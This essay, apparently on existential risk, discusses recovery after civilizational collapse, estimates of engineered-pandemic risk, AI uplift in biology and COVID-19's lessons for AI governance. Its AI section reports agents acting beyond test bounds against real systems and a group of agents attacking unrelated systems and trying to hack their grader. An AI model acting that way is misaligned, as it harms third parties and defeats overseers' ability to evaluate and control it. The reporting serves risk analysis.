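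Efficient systems may also tend to fail together. In an experiment that Rodriguez describes, participants ran simulated power companies that each supplied ten cities. When they could move spare power between cities, they were 35 times as likely to suffer a blackout in all ten. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* explores the broader possibility that a certain kind of complexity makes a society fragile enough to pose an existential risk.

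### How few people are enough

The minimum viable population is the smallest number of people with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000, provided the sexes are reasonably balanced. A smaller group would not necessarily die out, but harmful inherited conditions would become more common. About 10 million Ashkenazi Jews today descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have high rates of several genetic diseases, yet their numbers grew rapidly.

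Survivors would also have to find each other. If 800,000 people were scattered evenly across the world's land in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire, an English county, to find another. Rodriguez thinks this is manageable, especially while some vehicles still run, and expects people to gather along roads and near water. She worries most that fear of infection might keep survivors apart for a generation.

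Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even if the catastrophe does no other damage. In the 99.99% case, she expects droughts, storms and disease to reduce the 800,000 initial survivors to tens of thousands over the following decades, so the margin is thin. Those who remained would at least have experience living without modern systems, unlike 80,000 people who had just lost them.

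The choice of threshold also affects comparisons with other estimates. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors, which includes outcomes where the population is several times the minimum viable size.

### Independent groups and shared causes

Rodriguez supports these judgments with a simple calculation. Suppose that 8 million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, that each group has a 99% chance of dying out, and that no group's fate affects another's. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000, so humanity would almost certainly survive even if nearly every group died out.

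The chance of extinction depends heavily on the number of groups. It is 45% with 80 groups and 92% with 8. Rodriguez considers a 99% failure rate far too pessimistic for groups of 100,000 or a million people, since everyone in a group would have to die for it to fail.

By the same formula, if survivors live in groups of 1,000 and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, extinction becomes more likely than not when there are fewer than about 69 groups, or 69,000 people.

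The calculation changes if something could kill every group at once. If a shared cause has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of extinction becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99ⁿ

| Groups | People in each | Extinction if groups are independent | Extinction with a 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 5.03% |
| 80 | 100,000 | 45% | 48% |
| 8 | 1 million | 92% | 93% |

With 800 groups, the shared cause accounts for more than 99% of the risk. Adding groups or making each one hardier barely helps, because the shared cause alone keeps the chance of extinction from falling below 5%. With 8 groups, the shared cause hardly matters if each group has a 99% chance of failing. But if that chance is a more plausible 50%, the chance that all 8 fail independently is only 0.4%, and the shared cause again accounts for most of the risk.

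Uncertainty about conditions after a collapse has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that each group's failure rate is 98.9%, and a 10% chance that conditions are harsher than expected and the rate is 99.9%. The average is still 99%, but the chance that all 800 groups die out is about 4.5%, roughly 140 times as high as before. Nearly all of that chance comes from the harsher case.

Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculation understates the risk if the groups' fates are linked. She notes that a nuclear winter would affect everyone, that survivors everywhere might be too traumatised or distrustful to cooperate, and that an opponent might hunt them. If only one region remained habitable, a single drought or war could reach every group. She still thinks it is a fairly good assumption that the fates of scattered groups with little transport would be independent, and it probably is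 for local floods and crop failures.

Multiplying the failure rates of many groups can give a minuscule chance of extinction. If the calculation has no term for causes that would make groups fail together, the small result mostly reflects the assumption that they fail independently.

### Recoveries after past population losses

Europe after the Black Death is the usual historical example of recovery. England had nearly five million people before the plague and did not reach that number again until the seventeenth century, but farming, trade and government continued, and the survivors had more land and better wages. Europe lost nearly as large a share of its people as in Rodriguez's 50% case, without any general collapse.

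Mesoamerica lost even more. War, forced labour and repeated epidemics after the Spanish invasion of 1519 probably reduced the population of central Mexico by more than 80% within a century. Farming communities persisted, and several million people still speak Maya languages or Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. But the Aztec state was gone, and the Spanish ruled the survivors. This is good evidence that a people can survive enormous losses, but much weaker evidence that they regain control of their future.

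Europe and Mesoamerica both had advantages that the survivors of a worldwide collapse would lack. The fourteenth-century plague did not reach the Americas or Australia, so humanity's survival never depended on Europe's recovery. Mesoamerica received livestock, iron tools and settlers from Europe, which its epidemics had not depopulated, though the same contact had brought the diseases. Most people in both regions also worked on the land, with tools that a village could make or repair.

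*Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025), a history of societal collapse, shows how much the outcomes vary. Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people near the Mississippi, lost half its population within 50 years. A little over a century later, its people had abandoned it and much of the surrounding region, and nobody revived the city. The city of Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000, but people never left it entirely, and the eastern half of its empire lasted another thousand years.

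Kemp argues that many past collapses benefited ordinary people, because the fallen states had taxed, conscripted and enslaved them. He does not expect a modern collapse to have the same benefit. In the interview *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, he says that it would be worldwide, that rulers fighting to keep power would now have nuclear weapons, and that most people can no longer easily go back to farming or foraging. About 90% of people in the Roman Empire were rural farmers, while more than half of humanity now lives in cities.

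Kemp's pessimism is compatible with Rodriguez's view of extinction. A collapse could kill billions of people, be a disaster for everyone else, and still leave far more than 80,000 survivors.

Archaeology provides a broader record. *How long until recovery after collapse* (Jehn, 2024) describes a study that used radiocarbon dates to trace population changes over the past 30,000 years. Most declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest took about 2,000. Populations that had suffered frequent declines tended to recover faster. Jehn worries that modern civilization may recover more slowly because it has had little practice.

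### Obstacles to regaining industry

In 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez wrote a second piece on whether survivors would regain modern technology. It draws on conversations with Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book about rebuilding civilization from scratch, and Haydn Belfield, who contributed a chapter on collapse and recovery to *How Worlds Collapse*. Rodriguez published the rough draft more than two years later and warned that parts of it were probably wrong.

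Agriculture would probably return even if survivors lost it completely, because people in several regions invented it independently after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago. Industrialization is harder to judge, because it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and spread from there. Some historians think ancient Rome or China under the Song dynasty came close, which would suggest that industrialization is fairly likely to happen again. Others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, colonies, high wages and a culture of invention.

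Jehn estimates that going from hunting and gathering to industry would take about 5,000 years under good conditions, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, assuming each stage of development happens. Some countries have industrialized much faster with outside help. China cut farming's share of its workforce from about 80% to 25% in 50 years by using technology from countries that had already industrialized, but there would be no such countries after a worldwide collapse. Jehn considers a return to pre-industrial society likely and anything beyond that quite uncertain.

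Fuel could be one obstacle to recovery, since people have already burned much of the coal that was easiest to reach. But Rodriguez points out that some large deposits remain near the surface. One American open-cast mine produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850. Survivors could also make charcoal from wood and collect scrap metal instead of mining ore. She thinks there are enough resources to rebuild once or perhaps a few times, but is much less sure there are enough for repeated collapses.

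People might also lose essential knowledge. Islanders in the Vanuatu archipelago forgot how to build seagoing canoes and were stranded for generations. Europeans mostly lost the ability to build with concrete until 1824, even though Roman concrete structures were still standing. Modern survivors would have better records, since the world has about 2.6 million libraries, some 700,000 of them in countries that have no nuclear weapons and belong to no nuclear alliance. But much of what surgeons and engineers know comes from practice and is hard to learn from books, so the first decades would be important, while people with those skills were still alive to teach.

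In her draft, Rodriguez puts the chance of regaining technological civilization at 97% to 99.99%, but this is only the chance that no natural disaster would end humanity before it recovered. She guessed that recovery would take between 100 and 33,000 years, then applied the formula e^(−μt) from the bound on natural extinction, using the lowest yearly risk, 1 in 870,000. At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving is 99.99% over 100 years and about 96% over 33,000. At the more cautious rate of 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving 33,000 years is 68%.

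Either way, the figure is the chance that humanity survives long enough to rebuild, assuming it would rebuild if it had the time. It excludes permanent stagnation and all human-made dangers. Rodriguez now considers stagnation somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote the draft, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures over 1,000 years. In the model, a civilization uses up resources, collapses when they run out or a random disaster strikes, lies dormant, and then restarts with part of its original stock. In one future, a society starts with 700 units and uses 1.5 a year, so without disasters it lasts about 467 years. After 70 dormant years it restarts with 70 units, which last about 47 years. Across the ten futures,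 the rate of resource use and the share of resources available after a collapse affected the results most.

Blanco and colleagues' model illustrates how depleted resources could make later collapses come faster, but it provides little evidence about whether humanity would recover from the first. The model always restarts the civilization after a set delay, and Blanco and colleagues chose most of its numbers to fit fictional scenarios.

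### Survival, industry and good prospects

"Recovery" can mean that humans survive, that they regain industry, or that they regain good long-term prospects. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, an essay on how collapse affects humanity's long-term future, notes that writers rarely define the term. It proposes that a civilization has recovered once it regains enough technology to cause its own collapse, which means that a recovered civilization again faces the dangers of its own technology.

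After a collapse, humanity has to pass all three stages to avoid an existential catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 99% chance of surviving, a 90% chance of regaining industry if it survives, and an 80% chance of good prospects if it regains industry. The chance of a full recovery is then 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 71%. Extinction accounts for only 1 percentage point of the remaining 29% chance of existential catastrophe. Someone could therefore accept everything in Rodriguez's study of extinction and still consider a collapse a serious existential risk.

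Good prospects could fail to return for political reasons. A comment on the forum post *Irrecoverable collapse* names later global totalitarianism and worse values ending up in AI systems as dangers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a society could rebuild what it had lost and still end in permanent disempowerment. However, a collapse could last a thousand years and still be reversible. To show that a collapse is irreversible, someone has to explain why people could never restore what they lost.

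Further disasters could also interrupt recovery. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes feedback loops in which a threat weakens a system's ability to respond, leaving it more vulnerable to what follows. Rodriguez's study of extinction leaves out a second catastrophe, though it does consider fighting among survivors. A commenter objected that some groups might regain access to nuclear or biological weapons before anyone had restored treaties, a balance of power or a reliable chain of command. These groups might care more about revenge than food. The danger could be greater after a partial collapse, because more weapons would still work.

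The risk of permanent loss can add up over repeated collapses, even if recovery from each one is likely. Suppose every collapse has a 10% chance of causing permanent loss, and every recovered civilization has a 50% chance of collapsing again before it becomes safe. If L is the total chance of permanent loss after the first collapse, then L = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × L, so L is about 18%. Having less fuel left would make later recoveries harder and raise this total.

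### What COVID-19 adds to the identity

The recovery probability Q covers every global catastrophe, whether or not civilization collapses. To see what the pandemic contributes, let k be the chance that a global catastrophe leads to collapse, and let Qc be the chance that humanity then avoids a permanent loss. If we ignore permanent losses that happen without a collapse, then

P(permanent loss through catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × k × (1 − Qc)

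and Q is 1 − k × (1 − Qc). Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe this century is 10%, k is 25% and Qc is 0.9. The chance of permanent loss is 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.25%, and Q is 0.975.

COVID-19 gives some evidence about k, because food, power and payment systems kept working under strain. Their survival alone is weak evidence, since even pessimists expected it. Suppose k is 40% under one theory and 10% under another, and the chance that a pandemic as mild as COVID-19 would cause no collapse is 95% under the first and 99% under the second. Someone who thought the two theories equally likely in 2019 should have lowered their estimate of k only from 25% to 24.7%. Detailed records of how utilities coped with absent staff might justify a larger change. If the estimate fell to 20%, the estimated chance of permanent loss would fall from 0.25% to 0.20%.

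The pandemic provides almost no evidence about Qc, the chance that humanity would recover from a collapse. Someone who puts Qc at 0.99 and someone who puts it at 0.5 had the same expectations for 2020, because neither expected a collapse. But with k at 25%, the chance of permanent loss is 0.025% if Qc is 0.99 and 1.25%, or 50 times as high, if Qc is 0.5.

Economic rebounds after COVID-19 don't narrow this range. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) points out that recovery is possible after recessions, floods and wars, the shocks economists usually study.

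A high Qc would lower extinction risk only from disasters that leave enough people alive to recover. The leftover food and scattered farmers that Rodriguez cites would not make a disaster that kills everyone directly any less likely.

Better evidence about Qc would have to come from research on collapse itself. Rodriguez suggests exercises in which power-station operators, officials and military officers act out their response to a simulated catastrophe. She also proposes giving people a survival guide and basic camping supplies to find out whether they can light a fire and gather a meal without help.

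## Carrying the findings over to engineered pandemics

A disease that killed nearly everyone would leave few people to rebuild, so stopping it would matter more than recovering from it. Natural pandemics are very unlikely to be that deadly, so the greater concern is an engineered pandemic, caused by a pathogen that people deliberately altered or made. COVID-19 should be more informative about engineered pandemics than about most other threats, because the same kinds of hospitals, laboratories and governments would have to respond.

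An accidental release would resemble COVID-19 more closely than an attack would. An altered virus that escaped from a laboratory would probably start in one place and spread outwards, but an attacker could study how the world responded in 2020 and plan around it. Williams reports that the median biorisk expert in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected 0.5 laboratory escapes killing more than 1,000 people by 2050, and the median superforecaster expected 0.68.

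### Fodor's chain of steps

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic within a century at 1 in 30. Fodor (2020) argued in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, that this estimate is far too high because such a catastrophe would require five separate things to happen.

| Step | Fodor's probability | Main reason |
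|---|---|---|
| A pathogen that could end humanity is possible | 1% | It would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people |
| It becomes feasible to make within a century | 10% | Changing one property of a pathogen tends to change others |
| Someone makes and releases it | 20% | Few groups want to kill indiscriminately, and testing would be hard to hide |
| Public policy fails in every major country | 10% | Success in a single country would probably prevent extinction |
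| Medicine fails to respond in time | 10% | Far more research goes into preventing disease than causing it |

Multiplying these gives 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000, which is less than a ten-thousandth of Ord's estimate. Fodor warns readers not to take the numbers very seriously, but argues that an estimate broken into explicit steps is easier to criticise than a single figure. Ord did not show how he reached 1 in 30, and wrote that his estimates reflect more than the arguments in the book. *Exaggerating the risks*, a later series of posts, also argues that Ord gives too little support for the figure.

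The 99.9999% in the first step assumes that about 7,000 survivors could continue the species. If the threshold is higher, at Rodriguez's 8,000 to 80,000 survivors, a death rate of 99.999% might cause extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND describes a project whose team concluded that a deliberately designed pathogen could probably achieve a death rate close to 100%, but that some communities would isolate themselves and be very hard to reach.

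Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Fodor says that his do, but such probabilities are hard to judge, because whatever makes one step happen may also make the next more likely. For example, anyone able to make such a pathogen would probably be unusually capable, and so more likely to find a way around the defences.

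Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that an extinction-level pathogen is possible and feasible, and that each of the other three steps has a 10% chance. If those three steps are independent, the chance of extinction is 0.1 × 0.1³, or 0.01%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a highly capable designer is at work. With such a designer, each of the three steps has a 55% chance, and without one, 5%. Each step's average is still 10%, but the chance of extinction becomes

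0.1 × (0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³) = 0.17%

This is 17 times as high as before, and more than 99% of it comes from the case with the capable designer.

A link between steps can also lower the risk. A disease that doctors could not treat would frighten people into isolating themselves, so public policy might work best when medicine had failed. If policy failed in 2% of those cases instead of 10%, the total risk would be a fifth as large.

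The result also depends on how many steps the estimate is divided into. If Fodor had split the failure of medicine into failures of tests, treatments and vaccines, and given each a 10% chance, the result would have been 100 times lower, even though the actual risk would be the same. A very low probability obtained by multiplying many steps is therefore suspect unless its author explains how likely each step is given the earlier ones.

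### What changes when someone designs the disease

Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and human deaths are a side effect. A strain that kills people too quickly has fewer chances to infect others, which is one reason to expect natural diseases to stop far short of killing everyone. Someone designing a pathogen might aim to kill people, so the most lethal natural diseases are a poor guide to how lethal an engineered one could be.

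Fodor replies that a designer would face biological trade-offs too. A change that helps a pathogen spread may make it less deadly, and nobody understands biology well enough to set each property at will. Animal tests do not reliably predict what a disease will do in people, and large human trials would attract attention. These are strong reasons to doubt that a small group could design such a pathogen today, but they are weaker over a century because scientific tools will improve. An attacker might also release an untested pathogen, which would most likely fail or cause a smaller epidemic. The difficulty of testing therefore lowers the risk of extinction more than the risk of a lesser disaster.

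The success of islands is one of the COVID-19 findings that carry over least well to engineered pandemics. New Zealand had about two months' notice, but releasing a pathogen in several places at once could remove that warning. In the earlier example, 20 populations independently tried to isolate themselves, each with a 10% chance of success. If the loss of warning cut that chance to 1%, the chance that at least one succeeded would fall from 88% to 18%.

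The speed of the vaccines and the success of lockdowns also carry over poorly, because both depended partly on which virus happened to emerge. An attacker might choose a pathogen because it defeats human defences.

Findings about people and institutions, such as late government action, voluntary caution and unequal access to vaccines, are more likely to hold for engineered pandemics, because they depend less on where a disease comes from. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from early 2024, Ord says that people united against the virus for only a few months before dividing along existing political and national lines.

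Probably few people would want to cause such a pandemic. Fodor argues that a state would gain little from a weapon that might kill its own citizens. Such a weapon would also make a poor deterrent, since proving it existed could reveal enough for other countries to prepare. Many forecasters in the tournament also doubted that biological weapons have much strategic value.

One reply to Fodor pointed out that the Soviet Union put enormous effort into weapons meant to spread widely among civilians, whether or not that was rational. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet programme thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A large programme may therefore need only a few people who know its purpose. But the Soviet example is much better evidence of a desire to kill an enemy's population than of a desire to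 end humanity.

### How far the estimates differ

The tournament asked about engineered pathogens as well as natural ones.

| Outcome by 2100 from an engineered pathogen | Superforecasters (median) | Biorisk experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Catastrophe: kills at least 10% within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction: fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.01% | 1% |

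The superforecasters' median for extinction is about 300 times lower than Ord's figure and 50 times higher than Fodor's. Part of the gap with Ord comes from his broader definition, which also counts permanent losses that leave more than 5,000 people alive.

The superforecasters and experts differ by a factor of about four on catastrophe but 100 on extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how many such catastrophes would lead to extinction, about 1 in 80 for the superforecasters and 1 in 3 for the experts. COVID-19 can't settle this disagreement, which is mostly about what would happen after a tenth of humanity had died.

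The experts' 1% estimate is fragile because only seven of them answered the final survey. It is also hard to reconcile with their other forecasts. They gave extinction by 2100 a much higher chance than the superforecasters did, but their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, lower than the superforecasters' median. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two questions, or may have been thinking of routes that the questions left out, such as a release by an AI system.

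### AI assistance in biology

AI could affect several steps of Fodor's chain at once. Ord argues that very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but that as AI makes more people able to cause one, the chance grows that at least one of them will want to. If each capable person had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one would try that year would be 0.1% with 1,000 capable people and almost 10% with 100,000. Fodor responds to the general argument that better tools also reach the many people who work on preventing disease.

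AI systems do very well on written tests of biological knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Safeguards are far less common in specialised biological AI tools, and a survey cited in the same report found them in only 3% of 375 such tools.

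People with little training also do much better with AI on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The AI systems often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting all the help available. The British government's AI Security Institute (2025) found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

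Physical work is harder to learn from a screen. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt harmless tasks that resemble work with viruses. Half had only the internet, and half also had leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. With so few successes, the trial could not have ruled out even a doubling of the success rate from AI. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

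These results suggest that hands-on skill was still a barrier in mid-2025. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that relying on this barrier creates a false sense of security. The trial tested only novices, and trained scientists may be better able to use what AI tells them. The models it used are also now more than a year old. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give this assurance about its current models.

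In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its models for work that could support biological weapons. It did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm or treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. But some users had hidden their location or the sensitive parts of their work, and blocked users sometimes turned to other companies' models. Safeguards at one company can therefore push risky work elsewhere without stopping it.

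*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 top forecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but a model released in April 2025 had already reached it. If yearly risks of 0.3% and 1.5% stayed constant for ten years, the cumulative risks would be about 3% and 14%.

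The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the increase. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, but it fell to 0.4% if companies also prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. All these estimates concern epidemics that could be more than 200 times smaller than COVID-19, so they provide little evidence about extinction.

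In *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues that AI makes preparing for pandemics more valuable because the risk of an engineered one is growing. AI may also speed up vaccine research, but "faster science does not automatically mean faster defense", because institutions still have to turn discoveries into vaccines and deliver them, as poor countries' long wait for COVID-19 vaccines showed.

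Tabarrok recommends measures that do not depend on politicians being unusually wise in a crisis, including routine wastewater testing, libraries of vaccines developed in advance, and a dedicated pandemic fund. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND exercise about an AI-related outbreak, which also led to proposals for better biological surveillance and early warning.

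Ord favours cleaner indoor air and genetic sequencing that can detect an unfamiliar pathogen, possibly before anyone has symptoms. Both could work against natural and engineered diseases, and cleaner air would protect people before anyone knew an outbreak had begun. But governments would have to pay for both in advance, and Ord found spending on defences against future pandemics disappointing in Britain after COVID-19 and even worse in the United States.

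## Carrying the findings over to artificial intelligence

Even a pathogen designed to defeat human defences cannot make a new plan when those defences change, but a capable AI system might. Such a system might also permanently deprive people of control over their future without ever causing a disaster from which they could recover. COVID-19 is therefore better evidence about how people would react to dangers from AI than about whether they would recover.

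### Krakovna's argument about gradual progress

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna compared the pandemic with a slow takeoff, in which AI transforms the world gradually instead of suddenly. She used a definition by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades, so people would notice the change well before it reached full speed.

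Krakovna argues that COVID-19 offered the same advantages that lead many people to expect a slow AI takeoff to be safer, and that most institutions wasted them. In a slow takeoff, institutions could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem. Before COVID-19, governments had experience of SARS but did not adapt its lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. (Krakovna also calls the new virus more virulent, but SARS killed a much larger share of the people it infected.) Western governments had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, and most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, many people still dismissed the virus as no worse than influenza. Anyone who acted in time had to act before there was a consensus and risk seeming to overreact.

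She expects similar problems with AI. Powerful systems may fail in ways that weaker ones did not, and people may keep deciding that the latest advance is not real AI. Calling for early action would look like panic, while dismissing the danger would look prudent. She concludes that a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve.

After the Omicron variant appeared, Krakovna added more examples. Canada and Britain banned travel from some countries when Omicron was already spreading at home, and experts took a long time to agree that masks mattered and that the virus spread through the air. She also counted the lack of action on risky pathogen research as an ignored warning, though the United States has since banned federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. More hopefully, she noted that governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original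 virus, which suggests that small AI disasters could teach institutions to respond better to similar ones.

Some readers thought the comparison made AI risk look too hard to manage. Most governments took about two months to act on COVID-19, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus, but it would be fast enough for AI if the important decisions could be spread over years. Developers can also look for and fix the causes of failures in weak systems before building stronger ones, whereas nobody could fix SARS-CoV-2 before it emerged. However, this reply's author acknowledged that governments made decisions quickly in March 2020 because they were in a crisis, and that a slow takeoff might never produce one.

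Krakovna's argument is also about most institutions, not all. Some did much better, including those in South Korea and Taiwan, which applied what they had learned from MERS and SARS. AI and pandemics differ in whether a few good responses are enough.

### Whether AI meets the conditions for a strong reaction

People reacted strongly to COVID-19 because they could see the harm soon after its cause, still had time to act, and could protect themselves by staying at home. These conditions hold less well for AI.

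Harm from AI is harder to see than harm from a pandemic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the British government's AI Security Institute gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a computer-security puzzle, with internet access on and some safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic found four other incidents in its own records, all from tests in which an outside partner had connected models to the internet by mistake. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of these incidents. It missed the fourth, which dated from January and which Anthropic did not find until August.

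These incidents became public because Anthropic and the institute kept records, searched them and published what they found. Outsiders often have no other way to learn about such events. In 2020, by contrast, anyone could see overcrowded hospitals in the news, and statisticians could count deaths that governments had failed to report.

AI meets the self-interest condition least well. People who avoided crowds in 2020 were less likely to get ill, but a company that delays a new AI model loses money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model a month early earns a company $1 billion and adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $10 billion, ten times what the company earns. If the company would bear 1% of the damage, its own expected cost is only $100 million, so it still profits from releasing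 early. The people who use the model also benefit immediately.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that competition can also reward caution, because skilled people often choose an employer for its safety practices and rivals then copy those practices. This may work for measures that cost little, but is less likely to make companies give up a lead worth billions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the commentator Dave Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while describing a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is sincere.

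AI may also leave less time to act. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* compares the time between important changes in AI with the time institutions need to assess and respond to each one. If important new models arrived every four months and a government needed two years to study and regulate each one, the rules would always be six models behind. The gap would not necessarily be dangerous, because a rule can cover behaviour that no model has yet shown. For example, a rule against testing models on the open internet without close supervision would not need rewriting for each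 new model.

Political division could weaken the response further. In a 2022 online exchange about AI risk, one participant argued that AI raises almost every divisive question that COVID-19 raised and several more, such as whether AI systems have rights, whose values they should follow and who should control them. A reader of Krakovna's post feared that a dangerous AI system could find human allies who would block an effective response. The virus had no such allies, although many businesses opposed the restrictions.

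Another participant in the 2022 exchange gave a reason to expect governments to take AI more seriously. COVID-19 killed people and ruined businesses, but it did not threaten states, as AI might, and some governments gained power during the pandemic. Some governments have begun to treat AI as a security problem. In September 2026 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own.) The president of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, testified at the hearing (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). However, a government that sees AI as a threat may want to build more powerful AI before its rivals do. Amodei, who wants to slow development, also insists that authoritarian states must not build it first.

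### One success or no failures

Billions of people had to change their behaviour in 2020, whereas only a few companies build the most powerful AI models. An agreement among those companies should be easier to reach and check, but one failure could matter far more.

Humanity would survive a pandemic that threatened extinction if a single large population protected itself. But if one uncontrolled AI system could do worldwide damage, every company able to build such a system would have to keep control of it. If six companies each have a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all six succeed is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If each company's chance is 99%, the chance that all six succeed rises to 94%, but every additional company lowers it. A careful AI company cannot protect itself from a careless one the way New Zealand could protect itself from the virus by closing its borders.

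One participant in the 2022 exchange estimated that a good early response to COVID-19 was only one to two standard deviations better than the typical government's, and concluded optimistically that sensible responses are within human reach. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve, between 1 in 6 and 1 in 44 governments would respond that well. That is encouraging if a few good responses are enough to deal with a danger, but much less so if a single bad response could unleash it.

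### What people promised and did in 2026

The incidents of 2026 prompted a quick reaction. The one that alarmed Amodei most involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes a large group of agents that worked together to attack computer systems unrelated to their task and also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

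Amodei called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Under his plan, each leading company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposal.

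Rival executives took the danger seriously when it had caused little damage, which is some evidence against Krakovna's prediction that there might be no consensus until it was too late. But some people had called for a pause in 2023, and Amodei still thinks that call made little sense. He argues that the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling stronger ones. If consensus comes only once models are strong enough to study, there is less time to use what researchers learn.

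On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, with commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning it into binding regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

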